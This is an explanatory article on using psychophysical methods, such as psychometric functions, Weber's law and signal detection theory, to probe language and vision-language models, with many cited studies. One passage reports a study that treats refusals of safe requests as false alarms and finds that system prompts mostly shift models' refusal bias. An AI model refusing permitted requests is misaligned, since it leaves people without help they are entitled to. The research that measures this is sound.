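# Psychophysics and perceptual illusions as probes of language models

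## What is psychophysics, and what does it take to apply it to a language model?

Psychophysics is the branch of psychology that measures how a person's judgments change as an experimenter varies a physical stimulus in controlled steps. Gustav Fechner named the field in 1860, building on his teacher Ernst Heinrich Weber's experiments with weights. The experiments typically measure quantities, such as how dim a light can get before people miss it, or how much sugar a cup of coffee needs before it tastes sweeter than the last one. Since about 2023, researchers have run the same kind of experiment on large language models, the neural networks behind chatbots, and on vision-language models, which receive images as well as text.

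Psychophysicists never had direct access to anyone's sensations, so they worked from people's answers to stimuli. Their methods carry over to a language model, which has no eyes or skin but can answer stimuli in large numbers. Researchers can also read every internal quantity in the model during a judgment, change one of them and run the judgment again, which they can't do with a human observer.

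### Which of two lines is longer?

In *The length of a piece of string*, Devinck, Le Bohec and colleagues (2026) showed people two black lines on a grey screen for a quarter of a second. One line, the reference, was always 200 pixels long. The other had one of eight lengths between 160 and 240 pixels. The participant then pressed the left or right arrow key to choose the side with the longer line. The pair of lines is the stimulus, and one presentation together with its answer is a trial. The task is a forced choice because the participant must pick a side and cannot answer "equal" or "not sure".

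After many trials in random order, the experimenter plots the share of "test line longer" answers against the length of the test line. The share rises in an S shape from close to zero at 160 pixels to close to one at 240. This curve is called the psychometric function. The length at which the answers split evenly, the point of subjective equality, measures the observer's bias, and the steepness of the curve measures their precision. With plain lines and a 200-pixel reference, Devinck and colleagues found the even split at 200.5 pixels, so people had almost no bias. When they cut the test line into ten pieces, the pieces needed a total length of about 352 pixels to match the reference, and the curve was also shallower.

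To get a threshold, one picks a level on the curve and reads off the stimulus. Guessing between two sides gives 50% correct, so the usual choice is 75%, halfway between chance and perfect. *Marks, Channels, and Dead Ends* (2026) applies exactly this rule to a computer vision model that compares correlations in pairs of charts. The difference in stimulus at that level is the just-noticeable difference. For line length, the older studies that Devinck and colleagues cite put reliable detection at a difference of 1.5 to 3%. (Signal detection theory, a later refinement, separates how well an observer tells two cases apart from how ready the observer is to give one of the answers.)

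### Three laws

Those thresholds for line length are percentages for a reason. Weber noticed that the just-noticeable difference ΔS grows in proportion to the stimulus S:

ΔS = k · S

The constant k is the Weber fraction. *Psychophysical Methods* (Grose-Fifer and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of weights, for which the fraction is about 5% under good conditions. A person holding 100 grams needs 5 more grams to notice a change, and a person holding 200 grams needs 10. Each kind of judgment has its own fraction. For visual size, *Grasping follows Weber's law* (2022) gives an expected range of 2% to 6%. A drink must become 17% sweeter before people notice.

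Fechner went a step further and assumed that every just-noticeable difference adds the same amount to the sensation P. Each small step is then ΔP = c · ΔS/S, and summing the steps from the weakest detectable stimulus S₀ gives a logarithm:

P = c · ln(S/S₀)

With a Weber fraction of 5%, going from 100 grams to 200 takes about 14 just-noticeable steps, since 1.05 to the 14th power is close to 2. Going from 200 to 400 takes another 14. Under Fechner's law, the two doublings therefore feel equally large, though the second adds twice as many grams. Fechner never tested this by measuring how heaviness grows with weight, and his inference from thresholds to sensations has been controversial ever since. *Weber's Law as the emergent phenomenon of choices based on global inhibition* (2025) recounts that Wilhelm Wundt took Weber's law to describe how people judge, not how they perceive. Thresholds alone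 also can't show that the internal scale is logarithmic, because a linear scale with noise that grows in proportion to the stimulus yields the same thresholds as a logarithmic scale with constant noise.

In the 1950s Stanley Smith Stevens took a more direct route and asked people to put numbers on what they felt. A power law fitted most of the answers:

P = a · Sⁿ

The exponent n is called the Stevens exponent. For the length of a line it is about 1, so a line of twice the length looks twice as long. For the brightness of a patch of light in the dark it is about 0.33, so the light must be eight times as strong to look twice as bright. For electric shock Stevens found 3.5, so doubling the current makes the shock feel about eleven times as strong. As n approaches 0, the curve (once rescaled) approaches Fechner's logarithm, because (Sⁿ − 1)/n tends to ln S. Researchers can therefore use n to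 describe where a measured scale falls between linear and logarithmic. Weber's law and Stevens' law are both approximations, and both fit poorly for stimuli that people can barely detect.

### Illusions and adaptation

For measurement, an illusion is a systematic misjudgment that one part of a figure, called the inducer, causes. Psychologists compare the figure with a matched control that has the same layout but no inducer. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, the inducers are arrowheads. In *The perception of interpersonal distance is distorted by the Müller-Lyer illusion*, Bunce, Gray and Cook (2021) had thirty people compare two gaps, each between a pair of circles. One gap had a fixed width, and the other ranged from 70% to 130% of that width. Without arrows, people judged the fixed gap to be 98% of its true width. They judged it to be 116% when arrows outside the gap pointed in, and 86% when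 arrows inside it pointed out. The size and direction of the illusion both come from the same kind of curve as any other length judgment.

Vision scientists value such errors because they distinguish between theories better than correct answers do. Almost any sensible way of estimating length gets a plain line right, but few give the same wrong answer as people do when a figure misleads them. For example, in *Motion illusions as optimal percepts*, Weiss, Simoncelli and Adelson (2002) built an estimator of image motion that assumes that initial measurements are noisy and that slow motions are more common than fast ones. It made many of the same errors people make about moving patterns. On this account, the errors result from an assumption that usually helps.

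Inferring an assumption from an error is seldom that simple. Gregory (1997), in *Knowledge in perception and illusion*, held that illusions are evidence of vision's working rules only once someone has explained and classified them. Bunce and colleagues find that there is still no consensus on what causes the Müller-Lyer illusion, which is more than a century old. Some theorists attribute it to depth cues that the visual system wrongly applies to a flat drawing, others to a compromise between local and global features, and others to the statistics of natural scenes. Nor can one illusion represent the others. Jastrzębowska, Ozkirli and colleagues (2026), in *Is there a neural common factor for visual illusions?*, measured thirteen illusions in thirty people and found no significant correlations between a person's susceptibility to one and to another. The definition of an illusion is also disputed.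 Pinna and Reeves (2023), in *The future of perceptual illusions*, report the objection that Gregory's definition, "departure from reality", presupposes an agreed account of reality.

Adaptation is a change in the response to a stimulus after exposure to the same or a similar one. After a person has looked at a tilted line for a while, a vertical line appears to tilt the other way. *Visual adaptation and face perception* (Webster and MacLeod, 2011) gives the standard explanation, in which the visual system represents tilt by the relative activity of several channels, each responding to a limited range of angles. Exposure weakens the channels that respond to the tilted line, so the balance for the next line shifts away from it. How far adaptation transfers from one stimulus to another can indicate whether they share channels. For example, adaptation to a distorted upright face carries over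 only slightly to the same face upside down, which is evidence that the two do not share all their channels.

### How a transformer produces an answer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. Before the model processes text, a program called a tokenizer splits it into tokens, which can be words, pieces of words, digits or punctuation marks. How the tokenizer splits numbers matters for experiments on number. *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* (Cacioli, 2026) tested 26 values from 1 to 1,000 and found that Llama-3-8B received 25 of them as single tokens, while Mistral-7B received every one as several tokens.

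The model turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers (4,096 in both of these models), and passes the vectors through a stack of layers (32 in both). Within a layer, attention heads move information between positions. For each token, a head computes how much weight to give to that token and each earlier one, and adds a weighted mixture of their contents to the token's vector. A small network then processes each position's vector separately and adds its result to that vector. The vectors at each layer are the model's activations. In a vision-language model, a vision encoder converts the image into more vectors, which the language model processes along with those of the text.

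After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into a score zᵢ for every token i in its vocabulary, and the scores into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

The user sets the temperature T. At T = 1, the program draws the next token according to the model's probabilities; as T approaches 0, it always takes the most probable one. It then appends the token to the text and starts again.

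A probe is a simple classifier or regression trained to predict some quantity from a model's activations. Cacioli, for example, ran sentences containing known numbers through the models, recorded the activations at each layer and fitted a linear regression to predict the logarithm of the number. If a probe predicts well on examples it was not trained on, the information is present at that layer in an accessible form. A good fit on the training examples is much weaker evidence. With 4,096 dimensions and only 26 numbers, Cacioli's probe fitted perfectly at every layer, so the fit could not show which layer mattered. Even a probe that predicts well on new examples does not show that the model uses the information, because activations can contain information that does not affect the answer.

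Activation patching tests whether the model uses a quantity that a probe has found in its activations. The researcher runs the model on a prompt, replaces or shifts some activations partway through, lets the remaining layers finish and records how the output changes. The replacement may come from a run on a different stimulus, such as a prompt with a larger number in the same place. Cacioli instead shifted the activations by four different amounts along the magnitude direction that the probe had found, while the model compared two quantities. Ten random directions served as controls, because a large enough shift in any direction can disturb a network. An effect specific to the magnitude direction is evidence that the model's answer depends on it, at least under that kind of shift. A null result is weaker evidence, because the model may use the quantity in a form that a straight shift does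 not affect.

### Replacing the human observer

The stimulus can be text, such as the question whether "three dozen" or "twenty-eight" is the larger quantity. It can also be an image, if the model accepts images, or a vector that the researcher adds directly to the model's activations. Stimulus strength is then, respectively, the ratio of the two quantities, the difference in length between two lines in pixels, or the multiplier on the added vector. A brighter light delivers more energy to the eye, but "200" is a different token from "100" rather than a stronger input, so any regular effect of numerical size must come from what the model learned in training. Written numbers have a precedent as stimuli in human psychophysics, where Moyer and Landauer showed in 1967 that people decide faster which of two digits is larger when the digits differ more in value.

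A researcher can record either a sampled word or the probability of each permitted answer as the model's response. Using probabilities takes fewer runs, because a single run that gives "left" 0.8 and "right" 0.2 provides the values that hundreds of sampled answers would only estimate. However, the probabilities are not always available, and when a model writes out its reasoning before answering, they depend on the particular reasoning it wrote. Sampled answers depend on the sampling temperature, T. With two answers, the chance of "left" depends on the difference between their scores divided by T, so halving T makes the psychometric function steeper and the apparent threshold smaller without any change in the model. A person's answers vary because of noise in the nervous system and lapses of attention, whereas nearly all the variation in a model's answers to one fixed prompt comes from the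 random draw at the end.

Repetition needs the same care, because at temperature 0 a model will normally give the same answer to an identical prompt. In *Classical visual illusions in vision-language models under an instruction ladder*, Watanabe (2026) varied details that should not matter, using four versions of each drawing with different colours, sizes and positions, and three wordings of each question. The model answered every combination 16 times at temperature 1. Watanabe notes that these repeats estimate the distribution of answers to one prompt, not the variation between versions of a model. Thirty runs of one network are likewise a poor substitute for thirty people.

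Watanabe ran every trial in a fresh conversation, and there is good evidence that this matters. Marks and Vollberg (2026), in *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, asked models to rate how gains and losses of between £0.20 and £12 would feel, and fitted a power law to the ratings. When two models, gpt-5-nano and kimi-k2.5, rated each amount in a separate prompt, the exponent was about 0.16 to 0.20, a very compressed scale. With their earlier ratings in the context, it rose to between 0.34 and 0.56, and with all amounts in one prompt, to between 0.87 and 0.98, which is nearly linear. A model's exponent is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how the prompts were laid out. This dependence on context also makes adaptation experiments possible, since a model's weights ordinarily stay fixed during a conversation and earlier exposure can act only through the context.

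### Prediction, resemblance and mechanism

Researchers bring these methods to models for different purposes, and success at one of them often proves little about another.

Some researchers want a model that can stand in for human participants, who are slow and expensive. Mehmood, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Vision-Language Models for Image Quality Assessment using Psychophysical Data*, had six vision-language models compare pairs of images for contrast, colourfulness and overall preference, and checked the choices against human data. No model matched people on all the attributes, and a model that gave consistent answers across trials did not necessarily agree with people. A stand-in only needs to agree with people, whether it does so by processing the image or by recalling what people tend to write about such images.

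Anyone asking whether a model itself behaves like a human observer has to distinguish its own judgments from its predictions of human judgments. A model could correctly predict that people will call one Müller-Lyer line longer while its own length judgments are free of the bias. The wording of the question has to separate the two, which is why Marks and Vollberg asked for first-person ratings rather than a forecast of a user's feelings. The relevant evidence is the pattern of the model's own errors, specifically whether its thresholds grow in proportion to the stimulus and whether its bias reverses when the inducer does.

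Neither kind of result establishes how the model computes its answer. The vision model in *Marks, Channels, and Dead Ends* has thresholds that closely track human ones, but two very different procedures could produce the same curve. Researchers studying the mechanism use psychophysical stimuli because these vary one quantity at a time, which makes it easier to find and patch the activations that vary with it. The model doesn't have to resemble people for this purpose, and an error that no human makes can be just as useful. The researchers do need access to the activations. Cacioli had it, working with open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on a single graphics card. Watanabe tested Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5 through Anthropic's public interface, which returned answers and summaries of the models' reasoning but no activations.

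## How is a threshold measured in a language model?

To measure a threshold, an experimenter needs a stimulus that varies along one dimension. *The Computational Basis of Confidence in Large Language Models* (Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues, 2026) used pairs of noise patches (squares of random visual texture) that differed in contrast. The two contrasts always averaged 0.28. The difference between them, Δ (right minus left), ranged from about −0.40 to +0.40, and was close to zero in most trials. For each pair, a vision-language model had to name the patch with the higher contrast.

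### From answers to a threshold

The models answered with one of two letters, M or V. In half of the trials M meant left and V meant right, and in the other half the meanings were reversed. A model may tend to answer M whatever the image shows, but with the reversal this tendency biases the results towards left as often as towards right.

The order of the options in a prompt needs the same care, because it can greatly change a model's answers. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) asked models whether short German texts came from a human or an AI, and put every question in both orders ("human or AI", "AI or human"). A version of OLMo 2 that had not yet been trained as an assistant answered "AI" for 89% of the chat messages with one order and for 0% with the other.

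For each trial, Kumaran and colleagues subtracted the model's score for "left" from its score for "right". The sign of the difference gives the choice, and its size shows how strongly the model favoured that choice. One of their models, Gemini Flash 3, writes out its reasoning before answering, and its scores are saturated by the time it answers. They therefore cut the reasoning off at 90% of its length and asked for the answer at that point, which did not significantly change accuracy.

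The next step is to fit a curve to the choices. Kumaran and colleagues used a logistic function:

P(right) = 1 / (1 + exp(−b(Δ − m)))

Here m is the point of subjective equality and b is the steepness. The just-noticeable difference is the distance from m to the point where the curve reaches 75%, which is ln 3 / b. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, m was 0.019 and the distance between the 25% and 75% points was 0.088. The just-noticeable difference is half of that, 0.044, or about 16% of the average contrast. For the newer Gemma 4 12B, the just-noticeable difference was 0.019.

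Every estimate needs a confidence interval. A common method is the bootstrap, in which the researcher randomly draws a new set of trials from the original set, with replacement, and refits the curve. After a thousand or more repetitions, the interval is the range that holds the middle 95% of the results. Trials that share material should stay together in the draw. Laubrock, for example, resampled whole groups of texts that came from the same human original. With tens of thousands of trials, the interval becomes very narrow. For Qwen's m, it ran from 0.0180 to 0.0206. This interval applies to only one prompt and one way of making the images, and rewording the question could move the estimate by much more than the interval's width.

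A second task in the same study shows what the curve adds to an accuracy score. The models saw two circles, one above the other, and had to name the larger. Qwen chose the lower circle half the time only when its radius was about 5.7% greater than the upper one's. A further 3.2% raised that share to 75%. Qwen's size comparison was therefore fairly precise but heavily biased against the answer "below". When the circles were equal, the fitted curve put that answer at only 12.5%. An accuracy score combines bias and imprecision into one number, which also changes with the mix of easy and hard pairs. Very strong bias limits the method, however. Gemma 4 was so biased on this task that its accuracy was 50.9%, and Kumaran and colleagues left it out of the analysis.

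### Fixed levels or a staircase?

Kumaran and colleagues chose their stimulus levels in advance, which psychologists call the method of constant stimuli. An adaptive staircase instead chooses each stimulus based on the answers so far. In the simplest version, the difference shrinks by one step after a correct answer and grows by one step after an error, so it settles where correct answers and errors are equally likely. *Perceptually-Guided Adjusted Teleporting* (2026) uses this rule to find a point of subjective equality for distances in virtual reality, for which 50% is the right target. But in a forced choice between two options, one of them correct, guessing alone gives 50%. *Effects of motion cueing on longitudinal acceleration perception in a driving simulator* (2026) makes this criticism of an earlier study of drivers.

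The staircase can be fixed in two simple ways. The first is to shrink the difference only after two correct answers in a row. The staircase then settles where the probability of two correct answers in a row is one half (p² = ½), which means 70.7% correct. *MAME* (2025) uses this level for judgments of image similarity. The second is to make the steps unequal. At a target of 75% correct, errors are a third as common as correct answers, so the upward step must be three times the downward one. More elaborate procedures such as QUEST keep a running estimate of the threshold and update it after each answer. They need few trials, only 30 or 40 per staircase in the human experiment in *Transcutaneous auricular vagus nerve stimulation modulates auditory-evoked responses and conflict adaptation* (2026).

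Psychologists invented staircases because people get tired, but models don't, so researchers can test them at many fixed stimulus levels instead. In *Contrast Sensitivity in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Hernández-Cámara, Gomez-Villa and colleagues (2025) asked models whether an image contained a pattern, using 160 contrast levels, with 25 wordings of the question and 10 noise images for each combination. That makes 40,000 answers for each pattern size, which would take a person 33 hours at one answer every three seconds. Fixed levels can also be tested in parallel, whereas each step of a staircase depends on the previous answer. Testing them all shows how accuracy changes across the whole range, including any stretch where a stronger stimulus gets fewer correct answers. A staircase assumes that no such stretch exists and can settle on the wrong threshold if one does. It still makes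 sense when a model is expensive to run or an experiment needs very many thresholds.

### Where the variation comes from

Either method needs answers that vary. Without variation, the psychometric function would be a vertical step and the just-noticeable difference would be zero. With a model, the experimenter has to introduce the variation, and the meaning of the threshold depends on how they do it.

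The easiest way to measure a threshold is to sample the model's answers. If the difference between the two answers' scores is proportional to the stimulus difference Δ, with slope b, then the just-noticeable difference at sampling temperature T is T · ln 3 / b. At T = 1, this is the stimulus difference that makes one answer three times as probable as the other. It is a useful description of the model's scores, but not a limit on what the model can tell apart, because at temperature 0 the same model might get far smaller differences right every time. The point of subjective equality does not depend on T.

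Kumaran and colleagues relied on stimulus jitter instead. Every trial had fresh noise patches, and the circles moved by up to six pixels in each direction. These irrelevant changes push the scores up or down, much as noise in the nervous system changes a person's response to the same picture. The threshold then measures how large the relevant difference must be to outweigh irrelevant ones. It is more like a human threshold than the sampling version is, although it too depends on the experimenter's choice, in this case how much jitter to add.

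Paraphrasing the question tests whether the judgment survives a change of wording. Hernández-Cámara and colleagues found that the models' thresholds depended strongly on how the question was phrased, most of all in the InternVL2.5 models. If each wording moves the midpoint of the curve, pooling all the answers gives a shallower curve than any single wording does, so a model that is only inconsistent across wordings looks imprecise. It is better to fit one curve per wording and average afterwards, as that study did.

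When the stimulus is a written number, as in studies of Weber fractions, researchers can vary the sentence around the number, since there are no pixels to vary as there are in an image. For example, 200 might be a count of apples in one trial and of villagers in the next. The threshold then depends on how well the comparison holds across topics, and it may also reflect what the model has learned about apples and villages.

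Knowledge can even be the main source of variation. Kumaran and colleagues asked Qwen which city in each of 50,000 pairs had more people, and it got 61.8% right. According to the fitted slope, the ratio of one city's population to the other's had to be about 2.3 times its value at the point of subjective equality, where choices split evenly, for Qwen to choose that city 75% of the time. This threshold reflects Qwen's patchy knowledge of individual cities, not an inability to tell a number from its double.

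### Sensitivity and criterion

A threshold from a fitted curve needs many stimulus levels. Signal detection theory separates precision from bias at a single level.

Suppose that a model compares two quantities, A and B. It answers "A" on 90% of the trials where A is larger and on 40% of those where B is larger. If the two kinds of trial are equally common, its accuracy is 75%, the average of 90% and 60%. The theory assumes that each quantity produces an internal impression with some random noise, and that the observer answers "A" when the difference between the impressions exceeds a cutoff. The function z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve:

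z(0.90) = 1.28 and z(0.40) = −0.25

The gap between these is 1.53. It overstates the sensitivity to a single item, because a comparison gives the observer two impressions to work with, and the standard correction is to divide by √2:

d' = (1.28 + 0.25) / √2 ≈ 1.09

The criterion is minus half the sum of the two z values:

c = −½ (1.28 − 0.25) ≈ −0.51

Zero would mean no bias, and the negative value means the model is biased towards "A". Without the bias, the same sensitivity would give an accuracy of about 78%, so the bias lowers this model's accuracy only slightly. Bias can lower accuracy much more. A model that answers "A" on 99% of the trials where A is larger and on 80% of the others has an accuracy of 59.5%, which looks close to guessing, but its d' is about 1.05, almost the same as the first model's.

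If the model judges one item at a time, d' is z(H) − z(F), where H is the rate of hits and F the rate of false alarms. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) applies this to refusals. Refusing an unsafe request is a hit, and refusing a safe one is a false alarm. An instruction that makes a model refuse more of everything shifts its criterion but doesn't make it better at recognising unsafe requests. In the paper's results, system prompts, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model, shifted the criterion more than they changed d'.

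A hit rate of 0 or 1 makes z infinite. The usual remedy is to add half a response to each count and one to each number of trials, but this doesn't help much with a model that always gives the same answer. In 23 of Laubrock's 36 conditions, the model gave one answer to more than 95% of the texts. Laubrock therefore computed d' from the answer probabilities, averaged over both option orders. The area under the curve (AUC) is the share of pairs, each with one AI text and one human text, in which the model's preference for the answer "AI" was stronger for the AI text. Then d' = √2 · z(AUC).

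Several d' values were well below zero. For newspaper articles, the post-trained Qwen3 8B had a d' of −1.01, which means that in about three quarters of the pairs, its preference for the answer "AI" was stronger for the human text. A bias cannot cause this, because it shifts the preference equally for all texts. Accuracy may not reveal it either, because a model that gives every text the same answer scores 50% on a balanced set regardless of how its probabilities are ordered.

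Signal detection theory fits language models only if changes in bias leave sensitivity (d') unchanged. Laubrock tested this by telling the models that 20% or 80% of the texts came from an AI. The criterion moved in 48 of 72 comparisons, always in the expected direction, and the average shift over all 72 was 1.19. Sensitivity changed by 0.14. Reversing the option order moved the criterion by 0.78 and sensitivity by 0.16. Bias and sensitivity can therefore be separated well but not perfectly, and effects on d' of 0.1 or 0.2 are hard to trust unless the prompts are identical.

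Kumaran and colleagues tested a more demanding prediction. If one noisy quantity drives the choice, errors on easy pairs should be narrow, because the noise only just pushes the quantity across the cutoff. The score difference should therefore grow with Δ on correct trials and shrink with Δ on errors. This held for every combination of model and perceptual task they analysed except Gemma 3 on contrast, where the score difference on errors did not change with Δ. This is decent evidence that a score difference can serve as the theory's internal evidence, at least for simple comparisons.

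Yes/no thresholds seem to be a weaker measure of sensitivity, because a model that answers "yes" more readily gets a lower threshold without detecting patterns any better. Hernández-Cámara and colleagues defined theirs as the contrast at which a model answers "yes, there is a pattern" half the time. The curve they fitted starts at exactly zero for a blank image, so it doesn't allow for false alarms. If rewording the question changes such a threshold, the cause may be a change in sensitivity, in the criterion for answering "yes", or in both.

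### Does temperature act as a criterion?

A standard way to move the criterion in human experiments is to change the payoffs. If hits are rewarded more and false alarms are penalized less, people answer "yes" more readily, but their sensitivity stays the same. Temperature seems a plausible equivalent for a model because it changes the probabilities of the answers without changing the underlying scores. Cacioli (2026) tested this idea in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, a study registered before data collection.

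Three models (Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Mistral-7B-Instruct and the base version of Llama-3-8B) each answered 8,000 factual questions at each of seven temperatures from 0.1 to 2.0, for a total of 168,000 trials. Correct answers counted as signal and wrong answers as noise. The evidence on each trial was the average log-probability per token of the model's answer. Cacioli sorted the answers into 20 bins by this average and treated the bin edges as possible criteria, each with a hit rate (correct answers above the edge) and a false-alarm rate (wrong answers above it). These points trace a curve, and the area under it is again an AUC.

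Temperature changed both the AUC and the criterion. The AUC would have stayed constant if temperature moved only the criterion, and Cacioli had set 0.016 as the largest change that would still count as constant. From the lowest temperature to the highest, the AUC rose by between 0.071 and 0.146 in all six combinations of model and question set. The criterion moved from about −2.9 to as high as −1.4.

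The base Llama's accuracy on the trivia questions fell from 59.2% to 33.6% as temperature rose, so the rise in AUC does not reflect better knowledge of the answers. Cacioli argues that a higher temperature spreads out the log-probabilities, which separates right and wrong answers better. Temperature also changes which answer the model gives, and in this design that answer is the stimulus. By contrast, a person offered a new payoff still sees the same stimulus.

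Even with a fixed pair of answers, changing the temperature would affect d' as well as the criterion. If the model that answers "A" 90% and 40% of the time has the same scores on every trial of the same kind, doubling the temperature changes those rates to 75% and 45%. The criterion moves from −0.51 to −0.27, and d' falls from 1.09 to 0.57.

Cacioli also dropped the assumption that signal and noise vary equally. The slope of the curve plotted in z units estimates the spread of the noise divided by the spread of the signal, so it differs from 1 when the spreads are unequal. At temperature 1 on the trivia questions, the slopes were 0.63 for Llama-Instruct, 0.57 for Mistral and 0.78 for the base Llama. The slope is typically about 0.80 for people trying to recognise words they have studied. Cacioli concludes that the probabilities of correct answers vary more than those of wrong ones, perhaps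 because a model has learned some facts very well and others barely. However, a full fit of the unequal-variance model should give the same ratio, and for the base Llama it gave 1.17 and 1.38 on the two question sets, which would mean that the wrong answers vary more. The fit assumes bell-shaped distributions, which evidently don't match the data well.

The same problem affects the study's main argument for using signal detection theory, which is that it reveals differences that a calibration score misses. Calibration is how closely a model's confidence matches its accuracy, and Llama-Instruct's calibration error was slightly lower than Mistral's (0.089 against 0.112). Cacioli reports a sensitivity of 1.39 for Llama and 1.97 for Mistral, and infers that Mistral is the better discriminator and only needs a different criterion. But Mistral's estimate falls to about 1.5 with bins of equal count,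 and Llama ranks higher by AUC, which needs no assumption about the distributions (0.773 against 0.713).

Cacioli also checked the evidence variable, the log-probability a model assigns to an answer. These scores barely separated true answers from the models' own wrong answers, with a d' close to 0, but clearly separated true answers from wrong answers picked at random, with a d' of 1.7 to 3.4. The models therefore carry information about which answers are true, but an answer's log-probability also reflects how likely the model is to use that wording. This is a good reason to prefer tasks with fixed one-word answers, like Laubrock's.

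### How much must an image change?

In *Just Noticeable Difference for Large Multimodal Models*, Chen, Tian and colleagues (2025) made the largest attempt so far to measure thresholds for images. They made about 489,000 altered versions of 21,598 reference images. Some had blur, noise, JPEG compression or changes in brightness, colour or contrast. Others had an added patch or watermark, or showed a simulated scene from a slightly different camera position. Most types of alteration had 50 graded levels, and JPEG compression had 100.

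A model received the reference image and an altered version, always in that order, and had to answer yes or no, with an explanation, to a question such as whether there was any noticeable difference in contrast. The threshold was the first level of alteration at which the model answered "yes", provided that a second language model found no contradiction in the explanation and that the model also answered "yes" at the next two levels. Chen and colleagues averaged the thresholds over the reference images. They tested 20 models, all from 2024 and early 2025, and 12 people.

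| Alteration (highest level) | People | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 Flash | InternVL2.5-78B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blur (50) | 1.24 | 1.25 | 1.27 | 1.77 | 2.79 |
| Contrast (50) | 3.42 | 14.96 | 15.57 | 20.43 | 25.72 |
| JPEG compression (100) | 52.68 | 41.28 | 44.38 | 46.43 | 98.23 |
| Text watermark (50) | 1.73 | 25.15 | 20.37 | 28.72 | 40.95 |

Measuring thresholds showed how uneven each model is, whereas accuracy on a fixed set of image pairs would only have ranked the models. GPT-4o matched people on blur, but compared with people it needed more than four times as many levels of contrast and text watermarks about 23 levels stronger. The levels are arbitrary steps that differ for each alteration, so the overall averages that Chen and colleagues also report (12.73 for the best model, Gemini 2.0 Flash) have no clear meaning.

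The comparison with people also needs caution. Participants moved a slider to the lowest level at which they could see the image flicker, and small changes are much easier to spot in a flickering image than between two separate pictures.

The greater difficulty is the criterion, meaning how readily a model answers "yes". The procedure never shows a model two identical images, so its false-alarm rate, or how often it would answer "yes" to such a pair, is unknown. In a pilot with contrast changes, Qwen2.5-VL-3B reported a difference in 89% of cases on average, while most of the other models almost never did. In the main experiment, Qwen2.5-VL-3B's contrast threshold was 36.39, worse than that of the 7B version. A shift in how readily the model answers "yes" could explain both results, but there is no way to check without the false-alarm rate. Several of the smaller models gave invalid responses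 more than 80% of the time, so their thresholds near the top of the scale largely reflect a failure to answer in the required form. Wording mattered too, as naming the type of alteration in the question lowered the blur threshold by 38% on average.

Chen and colleagues then compressed the images in a question-answering benchmark to the level that each model had failed to detect, and counted how many answers changed. None did for GPT-4o or Gemini 2.0 Flash, so their thresholds identified data that could be removed without changing their answers, which an accuracy score could not have done. Qwen2.5-VL-7B had a JPEG threshold of 98 out of 100, and at that level its answers changed in 12 of the 14 parts of the benchmark, by 16% on average. The compression affected what the model computed from the image, even though the model did not report seeing it.

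## Do language models encode magnitudes as Weber's law predicts?

If a language model's answers follow Weber's law, its thresholds grow in proportion to the quantities it compares. A related question is whether its activations space quantities logarithmically. Most researchers have studied the activations, usually with written numbers. By 2025 they had published four accounts of how a model encodes a number that seemed to contradict one another.

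### Logarithm, line, circle or wave?

AlQuabeh, Bojkovic and colleagues (2025), in *Number Representations in LLMs*, reported that numbers are spaced roughly logarithmically in models' activations. They gave six models prompts of the form "7=7, 98=98, 1004=1004, 12=", where the model has to copy the last number, and recorded the activations at the final equals sign. The numbers were close to successive powers of ten. The researchers then used principal component analysis (PCA) to find the direction along which the activations varied most. With logarithmic spacing, the step from 100 to 1,000 along this direction would be as long as the step from 10 to 100, and with linear spacing it would be ten times as long. They also used partial least squares (PLS), which finds the direction that best tracks the numbers' values.

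Their measure of spacing converts into a Stevens exponent, which is 0 for a logarithmic scale, 1 for a linear one and negative if the compression is stronger than a logarithm's:

| Model | Exponent with PCA | Exponent with PLS |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | −0.08 | 0.42 |
| Pythia-2.8B | −0.27 | 0.67 |
| GPT-2 Large | −0.24 | 0.06 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.02 | 1.17 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.06 | 0.30 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.12 | 0.29 |

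AlQuabeh and colleagues trust PCA more than PLS, because PLS pulls the spacing towards the values it is fitted to predict. But PCA picks up whatever varies most, which need not be magnitude. In Llama-3.1-8B, the order of the numbers along the PCA direction only loosely matched their numerical order (rank correlation 0.41). The researchers also tested random letter strings with the same token lengths as the numbers. In Pythia-2.8B, the strings lined up by length almost as well as the numbers did by value, with nearly the same exponent (−0.28). A written number gains one digit for every factor of ten, so a model that tracked only length would also appear to have a logarithmic scale.

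In *Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly*, Zhu, Dai and Sui (2024) trained linear probes to predict log₂ x on addition problems with numbers of 2 to 10 digits. "Linearly" in the title describes the probes, not the spacing of the numbers. A straight direction in the activations therefore tracks the logarithm of the number, which agrees with AlQuabeh and colleagues. Cacioli, who studied Weber's law to settle this dispute, misreports the probes as favouring a linear target over a logarithmic one. The probes were also imprecise, with fewer than half of their predictions within 1% of the true number at every layer.

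That is not good enough for arithmetic, which the same models often get exactly right. Levy and Geva (2024), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, started from the models' errors. When the correct sum is 833, a model is more likely to answer 633 or 823 than 834, as if it had made an error in one digit. They trained a separate probe for each digit of a number. Each probe places the digit t on a circle at an angle of 36° × t, so 9 is next to 0. On numbers outside the training set, the probes recovered every digit 91% of the time in Llama 3 8B and 92% in Mistral 7B. A probe that used a single circle for the whole number succeeded less than 1% of the time.

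*Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers* (Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar regularity as a set of waves in the vectors that models assign to the tokens 0 to 999 before the first layer. Probes built from sine waves of many frequencies identified numbers that the probes had not trained on with near-perfect accuracy in almost every model. The exception, OLMo 2 32B, has little of the wave pattern but still gets only 0.05% of additions wrong, so accurate addition does not require a strong wave pattern. *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues, 2025) reports the same kind of pattern at nearly all later layers, for numbers in ordinary sentences about cooking or medicine.

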